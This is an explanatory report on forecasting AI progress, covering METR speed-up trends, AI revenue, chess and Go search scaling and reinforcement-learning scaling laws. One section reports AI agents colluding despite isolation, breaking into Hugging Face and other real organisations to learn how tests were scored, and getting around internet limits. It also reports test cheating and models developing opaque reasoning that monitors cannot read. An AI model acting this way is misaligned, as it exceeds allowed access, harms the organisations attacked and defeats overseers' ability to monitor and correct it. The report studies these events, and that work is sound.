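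People who follow the field full time were also surprised. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Even at the AI Futures Project, known for a scenario of runaway AI development in 2027, the most bullish author in August gave less than a 4% chance to a pace as fast as the one METR later reported, according to Globaia. On 10 November, all six of the project's authors said they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

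They may now be overcorrecting, because a one-time jump in pace fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does. If the pace stays doubled, 2027 will bring as much progress as two years did at the earlier pace. In the AI Futures model, a feedback loop would bring four or five years' worth.

### Revenue and use

An AI that could do a profession's whole job would be worth a great deal, but companies don't wait for that before paying. Combined revenue at the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026, according to Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

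Much of this apparent acceleration may come from the faster-growing company making up more of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one firm starts with revenue of 9 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their total goes from 10 to 37, then 181, then 1,243, so its yearly growth factor rises from 3.7 to 4.9 to 6.9 even though neither firm has sped up. Whether the combined growth is a sign of faster AI progress depends on whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it is most of the total.

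Use inside businesses has lagged. Companies had used AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) in only a single-digit percentage of cases across most business functions, according to Stanford figures that Globaia reproduces. The clearest evidence of partial automation comes from Anthropic, which divided the making of its models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate how much of each Claude did. The share in which Claude took a high-level request and did most of the work, with a person approving the result, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. None of the work was fully automated. Claude's ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task matched 35% of the time.

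The economic signs appeared gradually, before any profession was fully automated. Outsiders saw only parts of them because the leading developers were private companies, although Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public in November should bring fuller financial disclosure. Investors were the main group to act on these signs. Revenue pays for more computers, so this warning sign has so far sped up AI development.

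### Agents that broke into real systems

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack that had taken place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of hacking ability, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

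On 26 August METR published an investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

Other cases took longer to come out. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. OpenAI was quicker to report a case from 20 September, disclosing by 25 September that an agent in training had got around limits on its internet access.

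The scale of the incidents was sudden, but they had a precursor. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes many cases in which METR caught GPT-5 cheating on tests. Breaking into a company to learn how a test is scored is a much more serious version of the same behavior. Anyone reading that report could have predicted more cheating, but it would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate on it.

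The break-ins led companies to pause some training and testing, which the trends had not done. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the September case OpenAI said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models with tools, and it then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported.

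Governments did less. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. METR estimates that in October, after these events, Anthropic was moving at twice its earlier pace.

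### Reading the model's reasoning

Investigators could say something about the purpose of the July attack because today's models do much of their thinking in words. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. On a hard problem, it writes down partial results and reads them back, so some of the work has to pass through text that a person or another AI can inspect. This text can reveal an intention before the model acts on it, and can show whether a poor test result is genuine. METR used an AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, which the scores alone couldn't have shown.

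The warning that a model's written reasoning provides depends on how developers happen to build models, and it could disappear. The written steps may leave out what led to the answer, and a developer who penalises suspicious-looking reasoning may teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning instead. OpenAI reports that reading a model's reasoning is becoming less helpful to observers with GPT-6 Astra.

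ARC Prize's results suggest one way this could happen. Astra turned the unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and kept track of them in a shorthand it invented. It scored 99.9% with the harness that carries its reasoning from one request to the next in a form ARC Prize calls opaque, and 62.7% with the standard harness, where it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep.

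## Would AI built on search have improved gradually?

Search programs probably would have improved gradually at any task where they could simulate the consequences of their actions. Chess programs took about half a century to go from beginner to champion, and most of that improvement was nearly linear. The arithmetic of search explains this pattern, but it applies only where a program already has the rules, so it is much weaker evidence about how a general intelligence built on search would have arrived.

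### How a chess program searches

A chess program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers, down to a chosen depth. Programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. At that depth, an evaluation function scores each position, mostly by adding up the value of the pieces and adjusting for factors such as king safety. The program then works back up using a procedure called minimax. At the opponent's turns it assumes the opponent will make the move that is worst for the program, and at its own turns it picks the move with the best score.

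A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a search to depth $d$ covers about $35^d$ positions. Six plies means 1.8 billion.

Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has worked out that move A leaves it a pawn ahead. It turns to move B, and the first reply it examines leaves it a knight behind. B is already worse than A, whatever the other 34 replies lead to, so the program can skip them. If it always tries the strongest moves first, it needs only one reply to reject each inferior move. Only every second level of the tree then branches fully, and the number of positions falls to roughly $35^{d/2}$, which is fewer than 100,000 for six plies.

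No program knows the strongest moves in advance, but it can search to one ply, then two, then three, and use each round to sort the moves for the next. With ideal sorting, one more ply multiplies the work by $\sqrt{35}$, or about 5.9. The depth gained from doubling the computer's speed is therefore

$$\frac{\log 2}{\log 5.9} \approx 0.4 \text{ plies}$$

and ten times the speed adds about 1.3 plies. Speed has to grow exponentially for depth to grow steadily.

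Programmers later reduced the work needed to search deeper by giving up the guarantee that pruning never changes the answer. Their programs search unpromising moves less deeply. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan credits such shortcuts with reducing the factor by which each extra ply multiplies the work from about six to less than two. *Chess AI* (2021) describes how Stockfish, a leading modern program, combines such shortcuts with alpha-beta, which it still uses.

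### From depth to playing strength

The programmer Ken Thompson measured how much searching deeper helped his chess program Belle by playing versions of it against each other. Each extra ply added about 200 Elo points, enough for the deeper version to score roughly 75% against the shallower one. In a follow-up with Joe Condon, the gains shrank beyond seven plies.

Searching deeper helps only when it changes the move the program chooses, and that happens less often when the program already searches many moves ahead. Draws also keep the top programs' ratings close together. *The 2022 World Computer Chess Championships* reports that the three leading programs drew every game they played against one another.

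The benefit of extra search can decline steeply, although the evidence here comes from a program that combines search with a neural network. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), the network alone played at 1,658 Elo, and with 100,000 searches per move the program reached 3,251. The first 10,000 searches added 1,456 points, and the next 90,000 added only 137.

### The chess record

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against each other. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the best rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and finds no discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The largest, in 2008, equaled four years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses the same association's ratings but puts the jump in 2007, at a bit over five years. Both figures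 are well below ten years, and they may differ because AI Impacts uses judgment to extend the earlier trend.

Part of that jump came from the association moving some programs to a faster computer, just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists, which had kept their hardware, also jumped at about that time, so the new program caused part of the jump too.

The series ends two years before another possible jump. In 2020 Stockfish's developers began scoring positions with a small neural network, and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) reports a visible discontinuity in the program's algorithmic efficiency. The search method stayed much the same, so a long record of smooth progress with search doesn't rule out a jump from improving another part of the program.

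AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. That period runs from 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program played at around 800 Elo, to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and passed Garry Kasparov's record of 2851. The dates are approximate because the 800 figure comes from an unsourced graph, and the ratings of machines that play only each other aren't strictly comparable to human ratings.

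Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov nine years before that, in May 1997, by 3½ games to 2½. It ran on roughly 500 custom chips and examined 200 million positions a second. AI Impacts doesn't treat this win as the end of the crossing, because a six-game match doesn't establish who has the higher rating. A 1998 chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec puts Deep Blue at 2700 to 2750, well below the trend set by earlier machines. Regan estimates from the quality of its moves that it played at 2850 in the 1997 match, give or take 190.

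People had plenty of notice as chess programs improved. In 1968 David Levy, a strong player who became an International Master, bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet, but in 1989 the computer Deep Thought beat him 4–0. Programs had reached master level (a rating of 2200) in the early 1980s and a rating of 2400 in 1988, and Deep Thought soon had a grandmaster's rating.

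Even so, experts who agreed on the trend disagreed about where it would lead. Around 1990 Hans Berliner's group, which had built one of the leading machines, concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Deep Thought's builders projected a rating of 3400 from a search of 14 or 15 plies. The strength of Deep Blue, Deep Thought's successor, fell between the two forecasts.

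### How much of the progress was computing power?

Thorstad's point that exponential growth in compute brings only linear gains rests on a survey by Thompson, Ge and Manso, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). They collected data on the performance and computing power of programs in five fields, some going back to the 1950s, and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute.

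| Field | Gain with ten times the compute | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo | 49% | 104 |
| Weather: temperature 3 to 7 days ahead | error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration at BP | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

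Independent estimates support the chess figure. Belle gained 200 points per ply, and ten times the speed adds 1.3 plies, which makes 260 points. Deep Blue's designers had used an estimate of 200.

The 88% of variation that compute "explains" includes the effects of better software and anything else that rose alongside compute over the same decades, so it doesn't mean that faster computers caused 88% of the progress. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by pointing to engineers' tests, in which the same program does better with more computing time. Those tests show that compute helps, but not how much of the progress it caused.

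Some of the data are also sparse. The protein result rests on five systems, the only ones in some 200 papers with enough detail about their computing. The oil result covers one of an intended four companies, and was obtained only after the authors removed a trend of wells getting harder to find.

The chess line gives a rough estimate of how fast search could have improved with more money. Going from master level at 2200 to Kasparov's 2851 takes about 650 points, or 2.7 powers of ten in compute at 242 points per tenfold increase. Computing power in chess grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 powers of ten, so the climb should have taken about 19 years. It actually took about 15 if it ended with Deep Blue's win and around 24 if it ended with Rybka. Progress was slow partly because few people wanted to spend much on chess. At fivefold growth a year, the illustrative pace used earlier for language models,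 the climb would take just under four years. The relationship between rating and compute would be the same, but the public would have had a fifth of the time to react.

### A new search idea in Go

Computing power explains only 49% of the variation in Go performance. Part of the rest may be noise, since the authors had to infer many ratings from handicap games. But Go programs also changed method in 2006, so Go can be used to test whether a new search idea breaks the trend.

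Minimax worked badly in Go. An early position offers hundreds of moves, and *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) recounts that programmers struggled to find any reasonable formula for judging a board. Monte Carlo tree search needs no such formula. The program follows the moves that have done best so far, with some allowance for moves it has hardly tried, then finishes the game with random moves. It records who won, updates the win rate of every move along the path, and starts again. After many thousands of these random games, it plays the move that has done best. Go suits this method because stones stay where players put them until captured, so even random play fills the board and produces a result. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) explains that the tree also grows unevenly, with most of the effort spent on promising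 lines.

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) calls this a paradigm shift. Within a few years, Go programs rose from about 10 kyu, a middling amateur rank, to 2 or 3 dan, a strong amateur one. They then stalled around 4 or 5 dan until AlphaGo added neural networks, a decade after the original idea.

The rise covers 11 or 12 ranks, or about 1,100 to 1,200 points on the European Go Federation's scale, which counts 100 points per amateur rank. Go programs gained 84 points a year on average from the 1970s onward, so the rise equaled roughly 13 or 14 years of ordinary progress. A single jump of that size would have comfortably passed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but the rise came through several years of improvements by competing teams. Some of it came from hardware. In 2008 the developers of the program MoGo ran it on supercomputers, and the cost of the machines used for Go spiked.

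So a new search idea did break the trend in Go, making progress several times faster for a while. There was also warning, because programs were competing with professionals on a small 9×9 board by about 2010, while they were still amateurs on the full board, according to *FML-based Dynamic Assessment Agent for Human-Machine Cooperative System on Game of Go* (2017). Anyone following the tournaments could see progress surge and then stall. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that progress in search can speed up sharply without programs going from amateur to superhuman at once.

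### Search needs something to search through

Both kinds of search depend on a perfect simulator. A chess program can compute exactly which positions each move can lead to, and a Go program can determine who won each random game. Few tasks outside games come with such a simulator. The applied fields in the survey are partial exceptions, because equations from physics describe weather, seismic waves and the forces that fold a protein.

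Deep search is also wasted on a poor simulator, because errors compound as they do in a language model's long tasks. If a model of the world is 90% accurate per step and its errors are independent, it gets a whole ten-step plan right 35% of the time. Searching further mostly means planning for a future that won't happen. Chess programs have a perfect model of the game, so their ratings are almost no help in predicting when somebody will build a good general model.

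The best argument for a sudden step starts with the model's accuracy per step rising from 90% to 99%. A ten-step plan would then be right 90% of the time, and decades of work on pruning, move ordering and fast hardware, which had been useful mainly in games, would suddenly apply to almost everything. A single simulator good enough for many fields would bring them all within reach at once. AI Impacts describes a related view, that the mental moves needed for Go may be nearly all a mind needs, apart from some way of handling the variety of real situations. If so, the missing piece might be small and might arrive abruptly.

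The rarity of discontinuities in AI Impacts' historical cases doesn't show that AI built on search would have improved gradually. Those counts leave out the moment when something first appears, and the arrival of the first general planner would be such a moment.

AI Impacts replies that important inventions usually have similar predecessors. Even when a device is the first of its kind, people could usually already get the same benefit in some worse way, so a broader measure of that benefit changes much less. An AI that could suddenly transform the economy should cause a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have been improving for centuries. AI Impacts finds the arguments for a jump unconvincing but considers the question open.

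Whether AI built on search would have improved gradually depends largely on whether a crude simulator is useful, and weather forecasting suggests that it is. The leading European model divided the atmosphere into cells 210 kilometres across in 1979 and 9 kilometres across in 2016. American three-day temperature forecasts were off by 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 and 3.0 in 2017. Forecasts were useful even when they were less accurate, so governments kept paying for better ones. If simulators of factories, markets and laboratories had developed the same way, planning programs would have taken over one field after another, with visible profits, long before any of them was general.

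A gradual arrival is the better guess only if people build the simulators field by field. Weather models improved for decades without getting better at predicting markets. A program that learned one model of the whole world from data could improve in many fields at once, and the record of hand-built simulators is little guide to how quickly that would happen.

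## Does reinforcement learning have scaling laws?

Reinforcement learning has scaling laws, but each one describes a single environment (the game or simulated world in which an agent acts). Researchers usually had to change how they measured performance before they found one. An agent's raw score can stay flat for most of training and then jump, while a different measure of the same agent rises steadily.

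### Why the score jumps

A game's score depends on what its designer chose to reward. StarPilot, a shooting game, gives 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more skill to average 15 or 20. So the score rises sharply over a range where skill barely changes.

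Counting wins has a similar effect. Suppose an agent gains 500 Elo points with each tenfold increase in training compute, and its developers test it only against one strong opponent. When the agent is 1,000 points behind, it wins 0.3% of its games. With ten times the compute it wins 5%, with a hundred times 50%, and with a thousand times 95%. The win rate would stay near zero and then rise sharply, while the rating would follow a straight line when plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale. Measuring the weak agent's rating requires weak opponents, however, so researchers usually have many agents play each other.

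A straight line in Elo is a power law in disguise. Give each player a strength $\gamma$, such that player A beats player B with probability $\gamma_A / (\gamma_A + \gamma_B)$. The Elo rating is then $400 \log_{10} \gamma$, plus a constant. If the rating rises by $k$ points for every tenfold increase in compute $C$, then

$$\gamma \propto C^{k/400}$$

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, say that researchers sometimes missed scaling laws because they plotted Elo and didn't recognise the straight line as a power law.

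### Agents that play board games

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. It saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by having them play about 700 million games.

On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute followed the same pattern. At first extra compute made no difference and the agents played randomly. Then the rating rose by about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, until it levelled off at perfect play. Jones had wondered whether the curve would contain spikes, which might mean an agent had discovered some key insight, but found none.

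Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Curves fitted to small boards accurately predicted the curves for larger boards, and the error shrank quickly as Jones added more small boards to the fit. The fitted curves also predicted the point where agents on a larger board would start to improve, which nobody could have learned from the flat part of that board's own curve.

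AlphaZero agents also search ahead before each move, so developers can use compute for training or during play. On the 9×9 board, an agent trained with ten times more compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much compute during play to perform equally well. A developer could therefore preview a stronger agent by giving the current one more compute for search, but only up to a point, because Jones found that the benefit of extra search levels off for any one network.

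Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, where players try to line up five tokens and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. Playing strength grew as the 0.55 power of compute in both games, and as the 0.88 power of network size in Connect Four and the 0.87 power in Pentago. These trends held until play was nearly perfect.

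*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, found two games where the trend reversed. Agents playing checkers and Oware, a traditional African board game, improved with network size up to a point and then got worse. In Oware, agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play wasn't the limit.

The likely cause is that players in both games remove pieces until the board is almost empty, so many games pass through the same few endings. In Oware, large networks learned these easy and frequent positions very well but forgot some of what they had learned about openings, where good play matters more. Chess and Go games don't converge on a few endings. But Neumann and Gros found this explanation only after seeing the reversal, and anyone who had tested only small networks would have predicted further improvement.

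### Agents with no opponent

Many environments have no opponent to rate an agent against. Hilton and colleagues got around this by defining an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute that any network in the same family needs to reach the same score. Suppose a network in the family needs at least $10^{15}$ operations of training to average 10 points in StarPilot. Then every agent that averages 10 points has an intrinsic performance of $10^{15}$, even if its own training used far more. If averaging 15 points takes only slightly more compute than averaging 10, the five-point gain is a small increase in intrinsic performance.

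They fitted this formula:

$$\frac{1}{I^{b}} = \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{E_0}{E}\right)^{q}$$

Here $I$ is intrinsic performance, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $E$ is the number of interactions with the environment. The other symbols are fitted constants. The first term on the right is the shortfall from a limited network and the second is the shortfall from limited experience, much as in the laws for language models. The formula fitted results from three simple video games, a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a task of labelling handwritten digits. It did not fit the start of training, so that part was left out.

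Developers can use intrinsic performance to choose how large a network to train on a given compute budget, but not to predict a score that nobody has reached yet. For the best network at each budget, intrinsic performance equals compute by definition, so the straight line between them can't be used to forecast scores. Developers would learn how much compute a higher score takes only by reaching it. CoinRun, where an agent either collects a coin or doesn't, was an exception because the ratio of failures to successes followed its own smooth law.

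Work on value-based agents, which estimate how much future reward each action will bring, has a similar limit. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) shows that small training runs can be used to predict the best settings for large ones, and the best balance between data and compute. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) takes the same approach but rules out a general law for the score, because scores can be arbitrary and uneven. It uses the combined amount of data and compute as a stand-in for the score.

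In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) predicted performance in single-player games by comparing agents in tournaments. Two agents play the same 1,024 levels, and whichever scores higher on a level wins it. The win rates then give each agent an Elo rating. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of agents trained with $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP and tested it at $10^{19}$.

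For StarPilot, the line predicted a rating of 1,392 and the agents reached 1,312. For Craftax, a game of exploring, crafting and fighting, it predicted 2,267 and they reached 2,186. Both forecasts were about 80 points too high, equivalent to overestimating the training compute by a little more than a factor of two, which is good for a hundredfold extrapolation. Since both were too high, the trend may be starting to bend, or the one network size tried at that scale may not have been the best. Lines fitted to the raw score extrapolated much worse, and in Craftax the raw-score line didn't fit even the smaller runs well.

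The Craftax agents scored 54.0% on the game's benchmark, compared with a previous published best of 20.6%, but they used about 34 times as much experience as the earlier record holder. A leaderboard would show a sudden leap, although the agents' rating was slightly below the forecast. Ratings compare agents only with each other, however, so an outsider can't tell from a forecast of 2,267 what the agent will be able to do.

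A rising rating can also hide the loss of a skill. Early in training, the Craftax agents learned to fight for easy rewards. They then learned to enter the dungeon, where they could earn more. Because the dungeon door was open anyway, they stopped fighting on the first level. On a safety test for fighting ability, the agents would have seemed to be getting less capable. During this switch, a smaller network briefly overtook a larger one, which Zheng and colleagues suggest happened because the agents were swapping skills rather than accumulating them.

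### When the curve has a ceiling

Language models now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, and here researchers often fit an S-shaped curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) mostly training models on maths problems with checkable answers. They measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection, and fitted

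$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

A power law in playing strength gives useful warning from any part of the curve, because each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of Elo points. An S-curve is harder to extrapolate. When $C$ is far below $C_{\text{mid}}$, the gain is roughly $(A - R_0)(C/C_{\text{mid}})^B$, so a low ceiling reached early looks almost the same as a high ceiling reached late. For example, if $B = 1$, a curve with a possible gain of 40 percentage points and a midpoint of 100 units of compute starts out almost the same as one with a possible gain of 80 points and a midpoint of 200.

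| Compute used | Gain, lower ceiling | Gain, higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 20 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 67 |

After 10 units the curves differ by 0.2 points, which the noise in a real training run could easily hide. After 1,000 units, one gain is almost twice the other.

Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the first half of their largest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5% of problems solved, and the model levelled off near 65%. A power law with a ceiling, like the formula for language-model loss, was fitted to the same data and predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. An outsider who had picked this more familiar formula would have raised a false alarm. When the researchers left out the results from before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's predicted ceiling fell to 74%,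 which was still too high.

The successful forecast covered only a doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with a ten-thousandth of its compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that the plateau usually appears too late for most training runs to reach it, so several teams have fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute instead of an S-curve. Both fit the available data almost perfectly, even though only the S-curve has a ceiling. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in maths and less so in coding and planning.

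Even a correct estimate of the ceiling applies only to one training recipe. In one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, storing the numbers in the network's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer reasoning slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling, so it eventually overtook the model limited to shorter reasoning. A forecast that a system will soon level off is therefore weak reassurance, since the developer may soon change the recipe.

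### From one environment to another

These studies of game-playing agents train new agents for each game, and none predicts how well an agent trained in one environment will do in another. Results are mixed on the more modest goal of predicting one game's learning curve from another's.

The slopes are sometimes surprisingly similar. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 220 Elo points in Connect Four and Pentago, 241 in StarPilot, 224 in Craftax, and 242 for chess programs over their history. But Hex gave about 500, and Neumann and Gros don't know why. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because outscoring another agent on StarPilot levels isn't the same as beating it at chess.

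Even with the slope, a forecaster would need to know how much compute an agent needs to reach a given level, which varies enormously between tasks. Hilton and colleagues estimate that a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on labelling digits. They suspect that the delay between an action and its reward explains much of the difference. In the digit task, they varied how far ahead the agent looked for rewards. Once that horizon was long, the experience the agent needed grew roughly in proportion to it. If this holds more widely, training an agent to run a company, where the effects of decisions may take months to show, could require far more compute than game results suggest.

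Jones came closest to predicting one environment from another, since a 9×9 board is a harder problem than a 3×3 board, but both boards have the same rules. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single law covers all environments, and Neumann and Gros know of no complete theory that explains scaling laws in any kind of reinforcement learning. For language models, Khatri and colleagues found that progress on held-back problems was accompanied by progress on a separate maths competition, but they leave open how far such gains generalise.

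### What an observer could have known

If agents trained from scratch had led the field, somebody would probably have noticed that their ratings rose steadily with compute. Ken Thompson had already measured how search depth affected his chess program's rating, and chess players had used Elo for decades. Outsiders could also have done much of the work. Jones's training took about 500 GPU-hours on ordinary gaming hardware, and the best 9×9 agent took under three hours to train. No outsider could have repeated OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 with so little compute.

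Without language models to copy from, researchers might have taken much longer to find the laws for environments that have no opponents. Hilton's formula is essentially the one Kaplan and colleagues used for language models, with a new measure in place of loss. Jones thanks Kaplan for suggesting a comparison between the compute used for training and the compute used for playing, and Zheng's team borrowed its method for choosing network sizes from Hoffmann and colleagues. Otherwise, researchers might have looked at uneven scores for years and concluded that reinforcement learning was unpredictable, which *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* describes as the conventional wisdom about value-based agents.

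An observer with these laws could have predicted how much the next tenfold increase in compute would improve an agent at a familiar game. Forecasting progress in a new and harder environment would have required an easier version to extrapolate from. Hex has one because the board can shrink to 3×3 without changing the rules, but it isn't clear what the easier version of running a company or doing scientific research would be. Without one, an agent still in the flat part of its curve would have looked much the same whether it was close to improving or far from it.

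## Would agents trained from scratch have passed human level with little notice?

Agents trained from scratch would probably have given less notice than language models did, but more than the best-known example suggests. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, went from roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player to better than the best in about 25 hours of training. But if the climb is measured by the computing power a developer would need to reach each level, it looks more like one or two years, and earlier Go programs had already covered much of it. In the meantime outsiders would have seen superhuman game-playing, little commercial use and much misbehaviour.

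### Why imitation might slow progress near human level

A language model gains useful abilities early by copying what people took centuries to work out. But once it writes as well as its sources, more imitation does little to improve it further. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models get almost all their power from imitation, which is naturally limited to existing human knowledge.

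For most of its development, an agent trained from scratch is worse than tools people already have, so few outsiders would pay for it or study it. But it has no particular reason to slow down at human level. Byrnes expects that any obstacle that could stop such a system above human level would already have stopped it from doing any useful work. *Foom & Doom 1* compares this to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to become strongly superhuman.

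Imitation may limit a model less than this suggests. A model trained on the work of a million authors can hold more knowledge than any one of them, and developers have used reinforcement learning to make language models better than most people at mathematics and programming. Byrnes's argument is also about a future AI that learns as the brain does, which nobody can test yet. But DeepMind published its Go programs' ratings, so anyone can check the Go analogy against them.

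### What outsiders saw in Go

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman play. Few of the programs that played at levels in between learned from scratch. Even AlphaGo began with imitation, as DeepMind first trained a network to predict experts' moves. DeepMind then improved that network through games against itself and trained a second network to predict the winner. AlphaGo used both networks to guide a Monte Carlo tree search.

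*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports the ratings of the AlphaGo versions below. The rating for Crazy Stone, an earlier program, is an estimate read from a chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017).

| Program | Result | Learned from | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | strong amateur play | search with hand-chosen features | about 1,900 |
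| AlphaGo Fan | beat European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, announced October 2017 | self-play only | 5,185 |

The step from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo looked abrupt. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* quotes the president of the British Go Association calling the win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". Some of the jump came from hardware. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, programs at an event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors eleven months later.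 On its smallest reported hardware, AlphaGo was rated around 2,200, an amateur level, so the additional hardware alone raised its rating by more than 800 points.

How much notice people had depended on what they were watching. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was only a year too early. Someone waiting for a program to beat a professional had much less notice. DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui in late January 2016, and an expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) concluded that superhuman play was "within reach". AlphaGo began its match against Lee Sedol six weeks after the announcement.

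### One training run

AlphaGo Zero had a single network, which suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search used these suggestions to find better moves than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the game's winner, which made the next search stronger. In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself. A professional who played three games a day for fifty years would play about 55,000. Silver and colleagues report that the program learned smoothly throughout, and it then beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none.

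The same paper directly compares imitation with learning from scratch. DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to copy moves from human games. This network was stronger at first, as expected from Byrnes's argument, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. The copying network still predicted professionals' moves better, getting 54% right compared with AlphaGo Zero's 49%, so judging the two by their resemblance to human experts would have ranked the weaker player first.

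AlphaGo Zero also learned skills in an unusual order. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner, and by 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of territory and influence. But it learned ladders only much later, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things people learn. A test based on what human beginners learn would have made it look less advanced than it was.

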